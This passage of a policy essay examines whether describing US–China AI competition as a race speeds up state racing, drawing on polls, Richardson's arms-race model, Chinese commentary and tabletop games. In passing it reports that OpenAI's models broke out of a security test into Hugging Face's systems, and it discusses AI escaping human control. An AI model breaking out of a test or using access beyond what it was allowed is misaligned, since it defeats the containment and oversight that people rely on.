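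Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey that asked 2,702 registered voters what they would give up for America's lead over China in AI, which RAND did not ask. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if they might mean losing the lead to China. The same polling company had found a similar majority in March 2025, two months after Andreessen's post, although most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. A 2024 poll reported by TIME had found most voters sceptical of racing China without regulation. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes another poll with a similar result, though the group that commissioned it represents artists who want protection from AI companies.

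Most of the speakers in the first table were trying to persuade officials, a group none of these surveys tested. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." At least one such appeal failed in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters, Abiri recounts, warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

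## Whether the framing speeds up racing between states

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one side must win. Its critics worry about its use in lobbying and fear that it could create such a contest. American officials who believe that China is racing may race too, and China may then respond. The evidence for this is fairly good for chips and weaker for public spending. There is little sign so far that American talk has pushed the Chinese government into a race to AGI.

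### What would count as acceleration

In state-backed racing, governments spend, deregulate or restrict rivals to be first, partly in response to each other. Race framing speeds this up only if governments go further than they would have without it. Four signs would suggest that this is happening.

| Sign | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| More public money | Government spending above the earlier trend | Private pledges, output targets, renamed funds |
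| Weaker safety rules | Officials drop or soften a rule because of the race | A repeal they had already promised for other reasons |
| Tighter secrecy | New limits on publishing or sharing research and models | Ordinary commercial secrecy |
| A matching move by the rival | A step taken in answer to a particular step by the other side | Similar steps that each side takes for its own reasons |

The last sign is the hardest to establish. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) discusses the difference between a reciprocal build-up and two parallel ones. Two governments may both spend more on AI because the technology has improved, without competing with each other.

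The effect of the framing is also hard to separate from the effect of the result it describes. R1 would have worried American officials even if nobody had compared it to Sputnik.

### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, later worked out a simple mathematical model of arms races. It has one equation for each country:

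*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' arms spending. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions, which would make a country spend something even if its rival spent nothing.

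When *x* stops changing, the first equation becomes *x = (k/a)y + g/a*. Suppose *g/a* is 10 and *k/a* is one half for both countries, A and B. Each then spends 10 plus half of what it believes the other spends. Both settle at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. These numbers are illustrative and don't stand for dollars or yuan.

Suppose A overestimates B's spending by 10. The table shows what happens if A corrects the error after one round and if it never does. In each round, both countries react to the previous round.

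| Round | One-round error: A | One-round error: B | Lasting error: A | Lasting error: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 26.3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 23.1 |
| Eventually | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 23.3 |

The effect of a single mistake fades after the two countries have wasted a total of 10, but a lasting mistake permanently raises their combined spending from 40 to 50. The mistaken belief also becomes partly true, because B does spend more than before, and A may take the increase as proof that it was right to worry.

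Race framing could also do harm even if neither country misjudged the other. If it led each country to match 60% of the other's spending instead of 50%, both would settle at 25 even with perfect information. At 100% or more, spending would rise without limit. Better intelligence would help correct misjudgments about the rival, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of escalation.

Richardson's model assumes that spending falls again once a country learns the truth, but the United States kept buying missiles after officials knew there was no missile gap. The model also covers only money, so it can't represent a government that responds to a rival by cutting off its supply of chips. Its most important omission is private companies. In the model, governments decide how much to spend, whereas AI companies spend mostly to win customers and beat each other. A country could therefore have a very fast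 AI build-up even if its government left its own budget unchanged.

### The case that the framing fulfils itself

Concern that talk of an AI race could speed up racing between states emerged soon after China's 2017 Plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. The dangers they considered included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly described the arms-race narrative as a mistaken view of AI's risks that introduced new ones.

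Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the fullest recent version of the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see three dangers in a race to AGI and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

One is simply losing. At most one country can come first, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

Another risk is war. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. If one seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. The dispute over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, could start such a war. Rendall and his co-authors have doubts about this themselves. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence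 as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a data centre.

The third danger is losing control of the AI, a risk that earlier arms races did not have. Developers can build a powerful system faster if they don't stop to make it safe. A race would leave them less time for safety research, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together, and encourage secrecy. Officials might then accept a serious risk of disaster because losing to the rival seemed worse.

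In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. A country would race because it expected the winner to gain overwhelming power. But if superintelligence would give the winner that much power, rivals have strong reason to stop the country, by force if necessary, and the system would also be very hard to control. If superintelligence would give only a modest advantage, racing would be less dangerous, but there would also be less to gain.

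People who favour racing reply that a lead makes safety easier. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead for extra safety work and then negotiate from a position of strength. Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument to support chip controls. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan depends on the United States wanting to use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help someone seize power at home.

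This argument is mostly reasoning about the future, supported by the history of nuclear weapons. The claim that matters most here, that American talk could provoke China, is a prediction. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that the two countries are already racing, but they think China might feel compelled to join in if the narrative takes hold.

There is better evidence that the framing hinders domestic safety measures. The clearest case is the American executive order of June 2026 on testing new models, which Trump delayed over the race with China and then signed in a weaker form. That September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow improvements to their models. Ferguson quotes him in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) as wanting to "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". Trump played down the idea and declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

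Neither episode shows how much the framing added. Trump had opposed most AI regulation since he took office, and companies dislike rules whether or not they have Chinese competitors. But cutting the government's review period from 90 days to 30 was a specific change, and it followed a delay in which the race was one of the stated reasons.

Abiri's phrase "mutually assured deregulation" describes what would happen if both governments did this. Each would drop rules because the other might, and both would end up less safe, much as both countries in Richardson's model end up poorer. So far only one government has dropped rules for this reason. China has loosened some of its AI rules, but mainly in 2023, when its companies were behind and its economy was weak, and it has since adopted new ones.

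### The case against

According to Kempkey and colleagues, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that countries are not in an AI arms race in the strict sense because military spending on AI has grown too slowly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars also tend to think AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and a country that uses it to run hospitals better does not harm its rival.

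This is a good reason to avoid the phrase "arms race", but it doesn't settle whether governments are racing. The same scholars accept that a wider technological race could include an arms race in military AI. Kempkey and colleagues think arms-race dynamics are already visible in smaller wars, where armies test AI in combat and share what they learn with allies. Prestige can also drive a race that doesn't involve weapons. Barnhart, whose research the nuclear-analogy paper cites, found that prestige drove much of the contest in space and suggested a possible parallel with AI.

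Another objection is that alarm has sometimes produced safety measures. The Bletchley summit followed ChatGPT, and American testing of new models expanded after Mythos. Critics of race framing can accept this, because in both cases the alarm was mostly about what the technology might do. When officials worried mainly about a rival, as after R1 and K3, they responded with trade restrictions, device bans and threats of sanctions. An alarming result can therefore lead to more caution or more rivalry, and how people describe it probably affects which.

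A country that really is behind needs to know it, and this point is harder to answer. If A in Richardson's model underestimated B by 10 instead of overestimating it, A would settle at 13.3 and B at 16.7. Both would save money, but A would spend less than it would choose to if it knew the truth, and B would be ahead. An American government that ignored R1 because it found comparisons with Sputnik distasteful would have missed evidence that Chinese companies could catch up within months.

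Critics can reply that officials can learn this from benchmark scores, chip counts and security tests without also being told that one side must win. A Lawfare article accepts that AI superiority helps the United States "on the margin" and that the government can do much to protect it. But it argues that a marginal benefit does not justify skipping the usual cost-benefit analysis before deciding whether to regulate a technology.

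Whether a country is "behind" also depends on where the finish line is. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, Kelly (2026), a Democratic senator, keeps the language of a race but says the finish line must be economic opportunity for all Americans. On that definition, the United States could win without getting ahead of China. The word "race" can be used to argue for almost any programme, so it is a less reliable cause of state-backed racing than its critics suppose.

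### Who pays for the build-up

The strongest objection to the self-fulfilling argument is that governments aren't paying for most of what looks like a race. This is true of the United States but less clearly so of China.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | About $286 billion | About $12 billion |
| Government spending | $13.4 billion requested for military autonomy, fiscal 2026 | About $56 billion in capital spending on AI, a forecast for 2025 |

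The private figures come from Stanford HAI's 2026 index and leave out what large technology companies spend on their own data centres, so they understate private spending in both countries. The Chinese government figure is a forecast by Bank of America, which expected the country's large internet companies to spend another $24 billion. The two government figures cover quite different things, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

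Even with these reservations, the contrast is large. American private investment was more than twenty times the Pentagon's request, while the Chinese state may well have spent more than Chinese companies and investors. The Pentagon's direct payments to leading AI developers are smaller still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which were capped at $200 million each. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Two years later, private companies were still building the leading American models, mostly with private money.

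It is also hard to find a jump in public money that followed from race framing. The Pentagon requested far more for fiscal 2026 than the $1.8 billion it sought for AI in 2024, but most of the larger sum was for drones and other vehicles, which the 2024 figure mostly leaves out. The war in Ukraine had also given every army a reason to want drones. China's estimated spending is much higher than the few billion dollars that CSET estimated for 2018, but the 2018 figure covered only research and development, and data centres cost far more than research grants.

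Critics of the framing can answer that a government can support a private race with little money by speeding up permits, opening federal land or weakening a rule, none of which appears in a budget. They can also answer that a rival may not care who pays. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's success with AlphaGo to American state power. If the Chinese government counts Google's spending as the US government's, then in Richardson's terms it is reacting to something like the $286 billion rather than the $13.4 billion.

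Closer ties between the American government and American AI companies would make this interpretation more reasonable. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (roughly "From Technological Change to Global Governance"), reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle the government chooses. Zhou presents this as part of a turn from laissez-faire to national control. American officials might describe the plan as a way to share profits with taxpayers, but they can't control how Chinese readers interpret it.

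### Whether China is racing to AGI

The Chinese government's main AI programmes aim to spread the technology through the economy, and its leaders have said little about reaching AGI first. On 16 November 2026, they allowed *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, to publish an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan, which included an unusually blunt statement about where such a race might lead.

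Qing Yuan (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then do so faster still, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay also warns that algorithms could misjudge a military situation and escalate a conflict quickly, because automated command leaves less time for decisions.

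Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post's reasons for caution are that some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the alarming passage is only one sentence long. But the journal seems comfortable with the passage, since its website republished the section on risks on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?").

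The essay calls for firm red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also for room for companies to experiment. It does not call for slowing down. An earlier commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026), was more explicit and rejected any refusal to develop AI. It responded to an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach and its lack of attention to safety, but also criticised strict European regulation.

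Both pieces therefore serve China's interests by presenting it as the responsible power while leaving its companies free to catch up. The concern could still be sincere, since a government could reasonably fear losing control of AI and also want more of it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described in September.

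The November essay also makes a Chinese version of the self-fulfilling argument. The author complains that "individual countries" treat AI as a security matter, impose repeated export controls and form small clubs outside the United Nations. In the author's view, this has reduced trust between the major powers and held up cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The complaint is self-serving, since China would benefit if the controls ended. But the controls have clearly given Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chips and favour Chinese suppliers. This is the best example of a matching move in the history, although China's chip programmes began years earlier and the American controls also had military reasons.

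Chinese companies seem to see AI differently from the state. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The post describes Chinese AI companies as convinced that AGI is coming but not yet convinced about superintelligence. If that is right, they may pursue AGI without much thought for the dangers of superintelligence.

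Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent position allows for this difference. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He has also written that people connected with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. That claim goes a little far if it means that people in China don't talk about competition. Zhou describes governments, companies and laboratories everywhere putting resources into a fierce contest, lists the benchmarks on which Chinese models beat American ones, and says the gap is narrowing. But the contest Zhou describes is over market share, energy and influence rather than reaching superintelligence.

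The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. Rendall and colleagues cite its repeated loosening of chip export controls, including the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it.

Trump and Xi Jinping have also discussed AI. On 20 November 2026, the day after they met at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to Bessent, they also agreed that people should keep a role in military decisions. The official Chinese account, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail, so it is unclear whether anything will follow. But race framing had not made such talks impossible, even though they came four months after the alarm over K3 and American officials were still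 considering restrictions on Chinese models.

The same risks can also become a new argument for rivalry. Krasodomski (2026) wrote in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. An official who believes that only a democracy can be trusted with dangerous AI may conclude from a safety warning that the United States must move faster.

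### What happened in the simulation games

Researchers cannot test how 2025 would have gone without the phrase "Sputnik moment", but they can use games to observe how people behave once they think they are in a race. The 43 sessions described earlier used Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. An independent interviewer then helped the three lead facilitators describe what they had seen, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted their answers into twelve recurring patterns.

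Several of the patterns resemble the dangers that critics of racing describe:

- Players usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, with each country's companies on its side.
- Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- Spying was widespread, and players very often stole the trained parameters of a rival's model or the secrets of its algorithms.
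- The side that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner.

Good outcomes almost always required players to coordinate despite strong incentives to compete. Even when players agreed to slow down, they had trouble trusting each other and often cheated. Agreements between companies usually needed a government to impose them.

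The games are weak evidence that race framing causes racing, and mainly suggest how a race might go wrong. The designers built a race into the rules, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so players could hardly avoid racing. The findings also come from the memories of three people who work on those risks, and include no count of how often each outcome occurred. A better test would give some groups of players a briefing about a race and others a neutral description of the same technology, then compare how soon each group turned to secrecy or force.

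They did make all three facilitators more worried about a military conflict over AI. The facilitators also became more willing to accept China "winning", provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to see such a guarantee for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success.

### Proposals for showing restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could offer such a guarantee. In their scenario, American companies develop very powerful AI well before anyone else. Other governments might then fear, even mistakenly, for their countries' survival and attack first. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would convince them that it would not use such AI to destroy them.

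A country with bad intentions can easily make a promise, so Patell and Guest look for signals that such a country would be less willing to send. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. They see two problems with this. A bad reputation matters much less to a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait and then break it. The government's intentions can also change, because a new leader takes over or because power changes the current one. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which shows that a foreign government may not be able to rely on a president's commitment a few years later.

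The alternative, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the harmful action difficult or impossible. Some of their suggestions are fairly practical. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave, and the US government could change its procedures for using AI and for going to war. Other suggestions are more speculative, such as hardware that prevents anyone from building AI with certain abilities, or systems that lose their abilities automatically. Most of these measures would help only if foreign governments could check them, which would mean showing rivals some of America's most secret technology.

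Other governments don't know whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain one first, or whether it would use that advantage against them. Patell and Guest argue that modest measures, short of complete reassurance, could be enough to keep such uncertain rivals from starting a war. By the same reasoning, a president who announces that whoever wins AI wins everything removes some of the uncertainty that makes restraint feasible.

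Rendall and colleagues suggest an easier first step: sharing methods for keeping AI under control. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a country that wants to win has a reason to share them. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army, whereas the links did not make bombs more powerful. The *Qiushi* essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Governments would agree to cooperate on these more easily, but doing so would do little directly about the danger that most worried the essay's author.
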